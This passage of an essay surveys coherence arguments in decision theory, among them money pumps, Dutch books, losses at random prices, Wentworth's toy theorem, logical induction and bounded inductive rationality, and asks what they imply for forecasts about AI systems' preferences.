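Richard Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that whether behaviour is incoherent depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, no behaviour is incoherent. Someone who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip between three cities may prefer histories that include the trip. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the traveller looks incoherent, but this definition excludes some reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded. Even under this definition, the traveller never returns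 to exactly the same state, because they are older and have new memories.

Gustafsson replies to Schick that only differences it is rational to care about should count. This doesn't help a forecaster, because an AI system might care about differences that no rational person would.

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. Grace also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does. Grace imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the start and can use the gym less. The program may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it really wants its user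 to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

Grace also expects such changes to be modest. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it used to make. But this reply requires facts about what an agent wants that are separate from what it does, and Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside an AI system would count as a preference. Bales concluded that to predict AI behaviour, forecasters need grounds beyond the coherence arguments for thinking that AI systems will have some utility functions and not others. They might study present-day training methods, or argue that simple utility functions are more likely.

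The objection has most force against the idea that AI systems will repair themselves, since what counts as a loss to a system depends on what it wants. It has less force where losses are measured by something outside the system. If two manufacturers each lose $60 to a trader, the market penalises both equally, even if one purchasing system is incoherent and the other coherently values trading in a cycle. Training that scores profit would also penalise both. These pressures give the forecast more content, but they change it to a prediction that systems will avoid wasting money or whatever else the score measures. A system can do that while its preferences about everything else remain incoherent.

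## Losses where nobody is trying to exploit

In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey defended measuring beliefs through bets by pointing out that people bet all their lives. Anyone who goes to the station, he wrote, is "betting that a train will really run", and would stay at home if they doubted it enough. They stake the walk there on the chance of making the journey. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats every decision as a forced choice among sets of bets from an imaginary bookie. An agent can decline a literal wager, and usually should, because a bet at exactly fair odds has no expected gain and takes some trouble to place, but it can't avoid making decisions.

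The railway, however, doesn't set its timetable to exploit anyone's credences. A bookie selects bets that together guarantee a loss, while a traveller's bets depend on distances, fares and the weather, and may never combine in that way. Incoherent people can therefore bet often without losing anything extra. When nobody is exploiting incoherence, some other condition has to turn it into a loss. Swaps might use up resources in themselves, resources might be too scarce to waste, or an agent might face such varied choices that its incoherence leads to a loss in some of them.

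### A cycle among random offers

Suppose a tenant lives in one of three flats with the same rent, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each month, one of the other two flats falls vacant, with an equal chance of either. Moving costs $100, and the tenant would pay more than that to move to a flat they prefer. The tenant judges each vacancy as though there would never be another.

Whichever flat the tenant lives in, they prefer exactly one of the other two, so there is a ½ chance each month that they will move. If a move costs c, they lose an average of c/2 a month for as long as this continues. At $100 a move, that is $600 a year, or $6,000 over ten years. A tenant with a consistent ranking moves at most twice, from the worst flat to the middle one and then to the best, so they pay at most $200 in total.

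The cyclic tenant is worse off by their own standards. Whenever they return to flat A, they have the home they started with and less money. Once they have spent more than their strongest preference between flats is worth to them, they would rather have stayed put, whichever flat they now live in. Nobody planned this loss, though a removal firm may receive the $100. The firm earns the money by moving furniture and needn't know anything about the tenant's tastes. If the tenant carried the boxes alone and lost a weekend's pay, nobody would receive anything.

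A landlord who owned all three flats and knew the tenant's preferences could double the number of moves by offering, every month, a flat the tenant prefers to the current one. The landlord could also charge a fee for each move. If each preference were worth just over $400 to the tenant, the tenant would pay $400 a move, or $4,800 a year.

If c = 0, the cycle causes no loss, as when someone with the same cyclic preferences among three radio stations switches between them all evening. For losses to continue, the offers also have to vary. If flat B never falls vacant, a tenant who starts in A moves once, to C, and stays there.

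Foresight is a better defence here than against the Upfront Money Pump, which needs offers to come in a fixed order. Vacancies come up at random, and a tenant who thinks a few years ahead can see that moving will lead them back to where they started. A tenant who refuses to move at all is also safe. Random offers therefore mainly harm agents that are both incoherent and short-sighted.

### One budget, several prices for a life

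Stubbornness does not protect against losses that come from misusing a budget. Arbital gives an example based on an experiment from 2000, in which people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100,000,000 and a long list of options, including these three.

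| Option | Cost | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | About $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and the training but not the dialysis machine. He has spent $1,000,000 to save one life after refusing to save others for about $33,000 each. If he had bought the machine instead of the transplant, he would have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left to save others. No trader tricked him, and the lives would be lost even if nobody knew about his mistake.

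Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible and values every life equally. Then either Robert accepts every option below some price per life and rejects every option above it, or he could save more lives with the same money. He doesn't have to care about money or have a price in mind. If no option falls between $500,000 and $600,000 a life, and he accepts everything below that range and rejects everything above it, his decisions fit any price within it. The price exists because money he spends on one patient is not available for another.

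The single price per life fits only if each option is small compared with the budget. Robert can't afford a $200,000,000 programme, even if it would save 100,000 lives at $2,000 each. If he has $4,000,000 left, he may have to spend it on saving eight lives because he can't afford to save fifteen for $5,000,000. Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs of one.

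The argument also works if Robert cares more about some patients than others. Suppose he moves money from a treatment that would save eight old people to one that saves two children. He also moves money from a treatment that would save two children to one that saves four old people. Together, these decisions save the same number of children and four fewer old people. Each decision might be reasonable by itself, but the combination is a dominated strategy.

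However, scarcity doesn't force Robert to fill a preferential gap. He might be unable to rank saving more children against saving more old people, and choose any plan for which no alternative would save more of one group without saving fewer of the other. His spending might then fit one rate of exchange between the groups this year and a different rate next year. If he can't move money between the two years, this need not waste any lives.

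The example also assumes that Robert already has a consistent aim. He wants to save lives, so he fails by his own standards when he spends money where it saves fewer. It is less clear what would count as waste for an administrator with cyclic preferences about which patients should live. The hospital example therefore shows that an agent with sensible goals can lose by pursuing them inconsistently, which is a narrower result than a case for all four axioms.

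### A theorem without a trader

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth removes trades and money from the argument. In his model, an agent chooses an action at each step, and its current state and action determine its next state. The agent cares only about its state at a final time T. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every state and time.

A robot in a three-room building can move from any room to any other in one step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, room A must be at least as good as B and C, because a robot in A could have gone to either but stayed. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so the policy is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good.

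A cyclic policy leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that on the last step the robot moves to C if it is at A, to B if it is at C, and to A if it is at B. For this to be optimal, C must be at least as good as A, B at least as good as C, and A at least as good as B, so all three must be equally good.

Wentworth proves the general result by working backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best state that the agent can reach from it at the next step:

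V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S.

Suppose the agent could reach both X and Y from each of two states, but its policy takes it to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have the same value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent among them. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

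Wentworth concludes that coherence isn't really about trades or adversaries. He also uses the theorem to answer the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. That objection doesn't apply here because the agent must care only about the final state.

But the theorem applies to a policy's choices in every possible state, including states the agent will never be in. If the robot always starts in A, and A is the best room, it loses nothing by staying put. The case against its policy then depends on a merely possible starting point, just as a money pump can depend on a merely possible exploiter. The robot actually loses only if it sometimes starts in B or C. If it starts equally often in each room, staying put leaves it in a worse room two-thirds of the time.

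The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with preferential gaps is making a mistake. Suppose an agent can't rank an apple against an orange and always keeps whichever it has. It follows the same policy as the robot that stays put, and this policy is optimal only if the two fruits are equally good. But the agent never ends up with a fruit it likes less than the other. The theorem assumes a single set of values ranks all the final states, which amounts to assuming completeness.

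Several other assumptions limit the result. The agent has no memory apart from the state, so it couldn't follow Thornley's policy of remembering what it has refused unless the state recorded its refusals. The model also has no uncertainty, and Wentworth says making the agent unsure of its current state "completely destroys the proof". He expects the theorem to extend to policies that are only approximately optimal. If a policy comes within a small ε of the best possible result, states that had to be equally good can differ slightly in value.

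A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asks why a superintelligent AI should be one of the agents the theorem describes. Wentworth's answer to the objection about trivial utility functions doesn't settle this. He argues that if an incoherent system maximises anything, its goals must be mostly short-range, but that leaves open whether AI systems will care mainly about distant results. A later reviewer of the theorem recommends the example for a more limited purpose and observes that what counts as self-defeating depends on an agent's goals and environment.

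### Refusing a bet that is almost certain to win

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley complained that none of the usually cited theorems states that agents must maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. *Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to make this claim precise, then gives a counterexample to it. In its model, a single player doesn't know some fact about the world. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever that fact is, and better in at least one case.

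The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number. The player can pass, or play by picking any whole number. The player loses by picking the hidden number and wins by picking any other. Winning is better than passing, which is better than losing. Because any number the player picks might be the hidden one, no way of playing dominates passing.

Even so, nobody who maximises expected utility would pass. Let a be the amount by which winning is better than passing, and b the amount by which losing is worse. If the player thinks that k is the hidden number with probability p, picking k is better than passing when

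(1 − p) × a > p × b, or p < a / (a + b).

The probabilities of all the numbers can't add up to more than 1. Since there are infinitely many numbers, some must have a probability below any given positive threshold. Suppose the prize is a cookie and the penalty is death, which the player considers a million times as bad as the cookie is good. The player only needs a number with a probability below 1 in 1,000,001, and there always is one. So passing doesn't maximise expected utility, whatever the probabilities and utilities, even though it is undominated.

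This failure resembles money pumps' failure to enforce continuity. Like the person who wouldn't risk death for a second candy bar, a player who passes suffers no sure loss. A reader objected that someone who always passes is giving up free money. The essay's author replied that this objection relies on the odds, while the theorem is supposed to show that agents must think in terms of odds in the first place.

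The counterexample depends on there being infinitely many numbers. If the hidden number must be between 1 and 100 and the player thinks every number is equally likely, passing maximises expected utility as long as losing is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. The essay says that we can use the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to prove the missing claim for games in which only the first action matters. It leaves open whether the claim is true of games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

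### Bets at random prices

An agent that passes in this game avoids any strategy that is worse in every case, but it may still do badly on average. Averages also let us measure how much an agent loses by having incoherent credences when there is no bookie. Suppose a machine sells $1 bets at random prices, with every price from $0 to $1 equally likely. An agent with credence x in a claim buys a bet on it whenever the price q is below x.

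We can compare this agent with someone who already knows whether the claim is true. If it is true, that person buys at any price and gains 1 − q. The agent misses every bet with a price above x, so its average shortfall is

∫ (1 − q) dq, from x to 1, = (1 − x)² / 2.

If the claim is false, the person who knows this buys nothing. The agent buys every bet with a price below x and loses what it paid, so its average shortfall is

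∫ q dq, from 0 to x, = x² / 2.

Now suppose the machine offers one bet on rain and another on no rain, each at its own random price. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so an agent with the same credence in both has the same total shortfall whether or not it rains.

| | Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 | Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall on the true claim | $0.08 | $0.125 |
| Shortfall on the false claim | $0.18 | $0.125 |
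| Total | $0.26 | $0.25 |

The incoherent agent does one cent worse on average, whether or not it rains. A bookie would take twenty cents from it.

The two agents behave differently only when a price is between 50 and 60 cents, which happens one time in ten for each bet. The incoherent agent then buys a bet that the other agent refuses, at an average price of 55 cents. On average, it gains 45 cents if the bet is on the true claim and loses 55 cents if it is on the false one. Together these make a loss of ten cents, but each purchase happens only a tenth of the time, so the average loss across the two bets is one cent.

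The agent can come out ahead in a single round. If it buys only the bet on rain, for 55 cents, and it rains, it gains 45 cents. The one-cent loss is an average over prices, and that average is the same whether or not it rains. Neither a bookie nor the kindly buyer of a Czech book chooses the prices, so the prices don't systematically favour either side.

Suppose more generally that the agent has a credence of 0.5 + e in each claim. Its total shortfall is

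(0.5 − e)² / 2 + (0.5 + e)² / 2 = 0.25 + e².

It therefore loses e² on average because of its incoherence. A bookie can sell it both bets for $(1 + 2e) and pay back $1, for a profit of $2e.

| Credence in each claim | Average loss at random prices (e²) | Loss to a bookie (2e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $0.0001 | $0.02 |
| 0.55 | $0.0025 | $0.10 |
| 0.60 | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| 0.75 | $0.0625 | $0.50 |

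The bookie earns so much more because it always charges the most that the agent will pay. With credences of 0.6, that is ten cents above the coherent agent's limit of 50 cents on each bet. A random price falls in this gap only a tenth of the time, and when it does, it is on average five cents above 50. The chance of falling in the gap and the average overcharge both shrink in proportion to the agent's error, so cutting the error to a tenth cuts the average loss at random prices to a hundredth, while the bookie's profit falls only to a tenth.

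The loss to a bookie and the average loss at random prices are closely related, as the geometry in Pettigrew's *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) shows. The agent's credences are the point (0.6, 0.6). Rain is (1, 0), no rain is (0, 1), and coherent credences lie on the line between them. The closest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5). In Pettigrew's proof, the bookie sets the size of each bet by the difference between the agent's credence and a coherent one, which here means a ten-cent bet on each claim. The agent pays twelve cents for the pair and gets back ten. In dollars, this loss is the squared distance between the two points (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02), and the average loss at random prices is half of that. The bookie can therefore use the closest coherent point to choose which bets to sell, and the agent could do better by moving to that point even when there is no bookie.

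Being right about the weather matters more here than being coherent, so an agent can become coherent and lose more money. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has an average shortfall of 26 cents. If it became coherent by lowering its credence in no rain to 0.4, its average shortfall would rise to 30 cents. With credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain, its average shortfall would be 21 cents. A coherent agent does better than the incoherent one whatever the weather only if its credence in rain is between about 0.49 and 0.51.

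The cost of incoherence disappears if no price ever falls between 50 and 60 cents, because agents with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 then buy the same bets. It also disappears if the incoherent agent weighs both the possible gain and the possible loss by its own credences, which is the same calculation that kept it safe from the bookie.

### Decisions as bets

Real decisions rarely have prices spread evenly between $0 and $1. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how to replace the machine with whatever decisions an agent expects to face. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella.

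| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leaves it at home | −4 | 0 |

If Alice's credence in rain is x, the expected utility is x − 2 for taking the umbrella and −4x for leaving it, so she takes it if x is more than 2/5. The decision is therefore like a bet on rain at a price of 40 cents. It makes no difference whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.6, because she takes the umbrella either way.

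Each decision of this kind has a cutoff q and something at stake. Levinstein gives each cutoff a weight m(q), which is the probability density of facing a decision with that cutoff multiplied by the expected stakes. The average losses from having credence x then become

- if the claim is true, ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from x to 1;
- if the claim is false, ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to x.

Setting m(q) to 1 everywhere gives the results for random prices. For an agent with a credence of 0.5 + e in both rain and no rain, and the same weights for both claims, the extra loss from incoherence is

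∫ (2q − 1) m(q) dq, from 0.5 to 0.5 + e.

This is e² when the weight is 1 everywhere, and zero if no decision has a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.5 + e. If all the weight is just below the agent's credence, the result is almost 2e, which is what the bookie takes. In this respect, a bookie is an environment in which every decision has the cutoff that harms the agent most.

The statistician Mark Schervish proved the general theorem behind these formulas in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Losses of this form always make up a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent with a coherent credence of x never expects to do better by acting on any other credence. If every range of cutoffs has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, and the agent expects to do worse with any other credence. Schervish also proved the converse, that essentially every proper scoring rule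 corresponds to some set of weights.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for the case where the losses change smoothly. If a claim has probability p and an agent acts on credence x, its expected loss from the error is

∫ (p − t) m(t) dt, from x to p.

This is positive whenever there is any weight between x and p. The paper also extends the theorem from credences to estimates of quantities, such as how many millimetres of rain will fall.

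Levinstein reports that if a strictly proper rule is continuous and adds up the losses for separate claims, every incoherent set of credences does worse than some coherent set whichever claims are true, while no coherent set does. De Finetti had already shown that bets and squared errors lead to the same definition of coherence, and Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009) gave conditions under which other strictly proper rules do too. The credences that a bookie can exploit are then the same ones that do worse on average without a bookie, as long as the agent's decisions are varied enough.

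Levinstein doesn't present this as an independent argument for coherence. He assumes from the start that practically rational agents are coherent, because they would otherwise be open to Dutch books. The comparison doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require that agents treat their credence in each claim as a cutoff and that their beliefs don't affect whether the claim is true.

An agent that doesn't know what decisions it will face may also be unable to tell how to fix its incoherent credences, even if it knows they are losing it something. Which coherent credences are sure to do better depends on how the possible decisions are weighted, and there may be no set that does better under every weighting.

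Levinstein's examples show how uneven the weights can be. For someone deciding whether to insure a house, it matters a lot whether the chance of fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but hardly at all whether it is 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Most decisions that depend on rain have cutoffs near 0.5, and he doubts that any of his would change at a credence of 0.05 or 0.95. Almost nobody will ever have to bet on whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand, so incoherent credences about that do almost no harm.

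### How much pressure this creates

A loss of e² might be too small to justify removing the flaw that causes it. Suppose a system will face a million pairs of bets like the ones on rain, each for $1 at a random price, and becoming coherent would cost $500. The repair is worthwhile if 1,000,000 × e² is more than $500, or e is above about 0.022. If a bookie exploited every pair, the repair would be worthwhile if 1,000,000 × 2e were more than $500, or e were above 0.00025. An error of two percentage points would therefore be worth correcting if there were such a bookie, but not otherwise.

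More decisions lower both thresholds. With a hundred million pairs, the threshold falls to a tenth of its former value at random prices and to a hundredth with a bookie. Varied decisions can therefore push a system that makes many decisions quite close to coherence, but they become much less effective than a bookie as the remaining errors get smaller.

Cyclic preferences can be more expensive, because the cost of swapping doesn't shrink as an agent's preferences get closer to being consistent. The purchasing system's expected loss to ordinary suppliers was only $2, because their offers would hardly ever take it round its cycle. Suppose instead that each choice offered a switch to one of the other two contracts, picked at random, at an administrative cost of one cent per switch. Over a million choices, a short-sighted system would make about 500,000 switches and lose about $5,000. That loss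 would easily justify the $600 repair, even with no trader exploiting the system. If switching were free, the repair would save nothing.

These losses push an agent toward coherence mainly in the preferences and credences it uses often. A system that forecasts demand every hour may face thousands of decisions a year, with many different cutoffs for acting. Its credences about whether two competitors will merge may affect only one decision. If that decision's cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the system will make the same choice nine times out of ten whether its credence is 0.5 or 0.6.

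## Agents with limited computation and agents inside their environment

An agent can be unsure of things it could work out just by thinking, as well as things it has to observe, such as rain. If it hasn't calculated some distant digit of pi, it may sensibly have credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits. Suppose the digit is 3. A bookie who has calculated it can sell the agent a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and buy from the agent a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 3, each for ten cents. The agent ends up a dollar poorer. This loss is as certain as the one in the rain example, because pi could not have had a different digit there.

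The ten credences add up to 1, so a bookie who hasn't done the calculation can't guarantee a profit. If that bookie made the same two trades and the digit turned out to be 7, he would lose the dollar. Whether someone can exploit this agent therefore depends on how much computing they have done. Kennedy and Chihara made the same point about very complicated logical truths.

Vineberg shows that whether the agent is incoherent depends on what "sure" means in "sure loss". If somebody must be able to foresee the loss, the agent is safe until somebody calculates the digit. If any loss that follows from logic or mathematics counts as sure, the agent is already incoherent. But no general procedure can tell which sentences are logical truths, so on this second reading no agent could always check that it was coherent, and no bookie could find every Dutch book.

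*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding the second reading is. If some digit of pi is a 7, then every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule, under which an agent has to respect an implication only once it knows about it.

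Hacking's rule excuses the agent that hasn't calculated the digit, but it also excuses much worse reasoners. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 that each distant digit is 7, for no reason. A bookie who has calculated none of the digits could sell it bets on a thousand of them, charging 90 cents for each bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the bookie makes an average of about 80 cents a bet. No single bet is certain to lose, but the agent has missed a pattern that takes very little computing to find.

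### How hard it is to be coherent

Even when every fact is simple, checking a large set of credences for coherence can take far too long. With 50 yes-or-no facts there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days. With 100 facts it would need about 40 trillion years. Better methods often help, but George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

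The bookie has the same difficulty, because proving that a set of bets always loses can also mean checking every combination of outcomes. But a coherent agent has to avoid every flaw, while the bookie needs to find only one, which may be as simple as credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain.

Agents with limited computation may not be able to achieve even approximate coherence. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij made a similar point in 2011, when psychologists were claiming that the brain approximates ideal probabilistic reasoning. They cited proofs that approximating the ideal answers can be as intractable as computing them exactly. Approximation works for restricted problems, such as those in which each fact bears directly on only a few others, and they argued that a theory has to state the restrictions it relies on.

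Van Rooij and three colleagues argued in 2018 that an agent can't even behave *as if* it maximised expected utility if no feasible computation could produce that behaviour. This also limits forecasts that concern only AI systems' behaviour. More computing power makes more problems feasible, but it doesn't make an advanced system coherent about everything.

### Degrees of incoherence

If bounded agents can't be perfectly coherent, it helps to measure how far they fall short. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed using the largest loss that a bookie could guarantee. Doubling the bets doubles the loss, so they divided the loss by a measure of the amount at stake. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses 20 cents on two $1 bets, or 10 cents per dollar staked.

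Suppose this agent also has a credence of 0.55 in both an unrelated claim and its negation. It now has two flaws, but its score is still 10 cents, because a bookie gets the best rate by betting only on the weather. The philosopher Julia Staffel argued in 2015 that a measure of overall incoherence should count both flaws. One way is to limit the bookie to a $1 bet on each claim and add up the guaranteed losses, 20 cents for the weather and 10 cents for the other claim.

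These measures let a bounded agent see whether it is becoming more coherent, but they are poor guides to uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the agent has credence 0.1 in each possible digit, and the digit is really 3. With one $1 bet on each possibility, an all-knowing bookie can gain ten cents on each of the nine wrong digits and 90 cents on the right one, or $1.80 in total. A reckless agent that picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it loses nothing if it is right and $2 if it is wrong. Since it is wrong nine times out of ten, it also loses $1.80 on average.

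By this standard, sensible uncertainty is no better than a blind guess, but random prices distinguish the two. If a machine sells a bet on each of the ten possibilities at its own random price, the uncertain agent does 45 cents worse on average than someone who knows the digit, and the guesser does 90 cents worse. The all-knowing bookie is the wrong test for a bounded agent, because the agent loses money for not having done a calculation it may have had no chance of doing.

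### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues respond by limiting the bookie as well. *Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems, for example by listing on day n every sentence with a proof of at most n characters.

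A trader is a strategy that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. The strategy for day n must be computable in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A trader can therefore detect many patterns, but it can't carry out a calculation whose length grows exponentially.

We value a trader's shares and cash each day in every way consistent with the basic rules of logic and what the deductive process has published. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit.

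Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing whether a sentence is true, by buying both the sentence and its negation when together they cost less than $1.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices. This condition is much weaker than a ban on Dutch books, because the reasoner may lose money to a trader for a long time as long as its total loss stays limited.

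The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed doesn't wait for real traders to arrive. It simulates them, and each day it does the following.

1. It adds another trader from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could exceed it. To avoid having to guess the right budget, it runs versions of the same trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
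3. It combines them all into one large trader, giving less weight to those later in the list and to those with larger budgets.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing that day, whichever sentences are true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half as much again on each later day.

The large trader's total gains therefore never reach $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and its losses from all the others are limited. Since the large trader can't exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

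The reasoner is safe only from traders with limited computing power. A trader with enough extra time to calculate distant digits of pi could take money from it on every digit, as the bookie did. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience. They say the same method would work against traders restricted to linear time but would produce a less capable reasoner.

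The guarantee also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first million days, and it would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give the time its credence in a provable sentence takes to come close to 1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. A finite record of losses therefore couldn't show that an AI system had failed this test.

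### Whether good reasoning depends on rivals

Some readers have inferred from the criterion that what counts as good reasoning depends on the reasoner's rivals. They suggest that a reasoner would face no pressure to reach the right answer in a reasonable time if nobody could take money from it for being slow.

The inference is partly right, because the choice of traders determines which patterns a reasoner has to notice. A reasoner that withstands only linear-time traders may miss patterns that a polynomial-time trader would find. But the choice of traders doesn't determine which answers are correct. A share in a theorem is worth $1 because the theorem is true, however other traders bet. If every popular strategy made the same mistake, a trader that bet against them would profit, and the list of traders includes that one too.

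The criterion therefore implies a good deal about accuracy. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the following about every logical inductor.

- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give the nth theorem a credence close to 1 by day n, even if its proof won't appear until much later.
- If distant digits of pi really are hard to predict, its credence that the nth is a 7 approaches 10%.
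- If exactly one of several sentences must be true, it learns to make their credences add up to about 1, even before it can tell which is true.
- In the limit, its credences obey the laws of probability.

Accuracy of this kind is useful even when there are no rivals. Suppose a machine sells bets on distant digits being 7, at random prices, and a tenth of the digits are 7s. On average, an agent with credence 0.9 earns 36.5 cents less per bet offered than someone who knows the digits, while an agent with credence 0.1 earns only 4.5 cents less. The machine isn't designed to exploit anyone, but the first agent still has a strong reason to change its credence.

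Good reasoning can look bad for long periods. *Logical Induction* describes a run of a billion sentences that are all true or all false depending on whether one distant digit is even. A reasoner that can't calculate the digit should have credence 0.5 in each sentence, but all billion may turn out to be true. Its credences would seem badly wrong, although no reasoner with the same resources could have done better.

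The definition in this theory treats traders only as possible exploiters, but in the algorithm they are programs that the reasoner runs inside itself to correct its beliefs, and no money changes hands. A developer could use the same method to train an AI system that never meets a real trader. But the developer would need a reason other than the threat of exploitation to want accurate beliefs, and would have to pay for the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

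### Learning to choose without knowing all of mathematics

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and never finds out what reward the other options would have given. For example, it might choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi, either 0 or 1. If it can't predict such digits, it should take the 0.6.

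The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent not expect more on average than it gets. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the digit of pi and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average. That is more than the hypothesis promised, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.49 whenever this option is available. Since the agent may not expect more than it gets, it must also earn at least that much on average. Another hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. The agent learns from hypotheses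 like these to choose the digit when the sure amount is below 0.5 and the sure amount when it is higher.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among its hypotheses before each decision. The highest-bidding hypothesis determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward run out of money, but small allowances let every hypothesis bid again occasionally.

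If an option always guarantees a certain amount and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. An agent that can always walk away for free will eventually stop paying, or pay so rarely that its average loss approaches zero. The agent learns this from its rewards, so it doesn't matter whether an exploiter or bad luck caused its losses.

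This protection requires less coherence than Dutch-book arguments call for. The agent's credences don't need to obey the laws of probability, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their theory would imply something like the coherence of a logical inductor. But the theory measures every reward on a single numerical scale, so it can't be used to work out what Mr S., whose cyclic preferences don't fit on such a scale, should learn. The agent also considers only the reward from its present decision and ignores the decision's effect on later ones.

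The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if it considers every hypothesis that can run within some time limit, it can't in general run within that limit itself. An agent that defends against every strategy of a given complexity therefore needs more computation than any one of those strategies.

Another approach, bounded optimality, judges an agent's program instead of its individual choices. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* develops this standard, which calls a program boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the environment it will face. Being exploitable counts against a program only if that environment contains an exploiter, so the best program for a world without bookies might be easy for a bookie to exploit.

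### A seller who predicts the buyer

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so others can study it and predict its choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who profits by predicting a buyer's choices in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). The buyer follows causal decision theory, a popular version of expected utility theory that judges each option by what choosing it would cause.

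The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that the buyer was not expected to buy. Both know that the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3. The buyer therefore pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average, and the seller makes an average profit of 25 cents.

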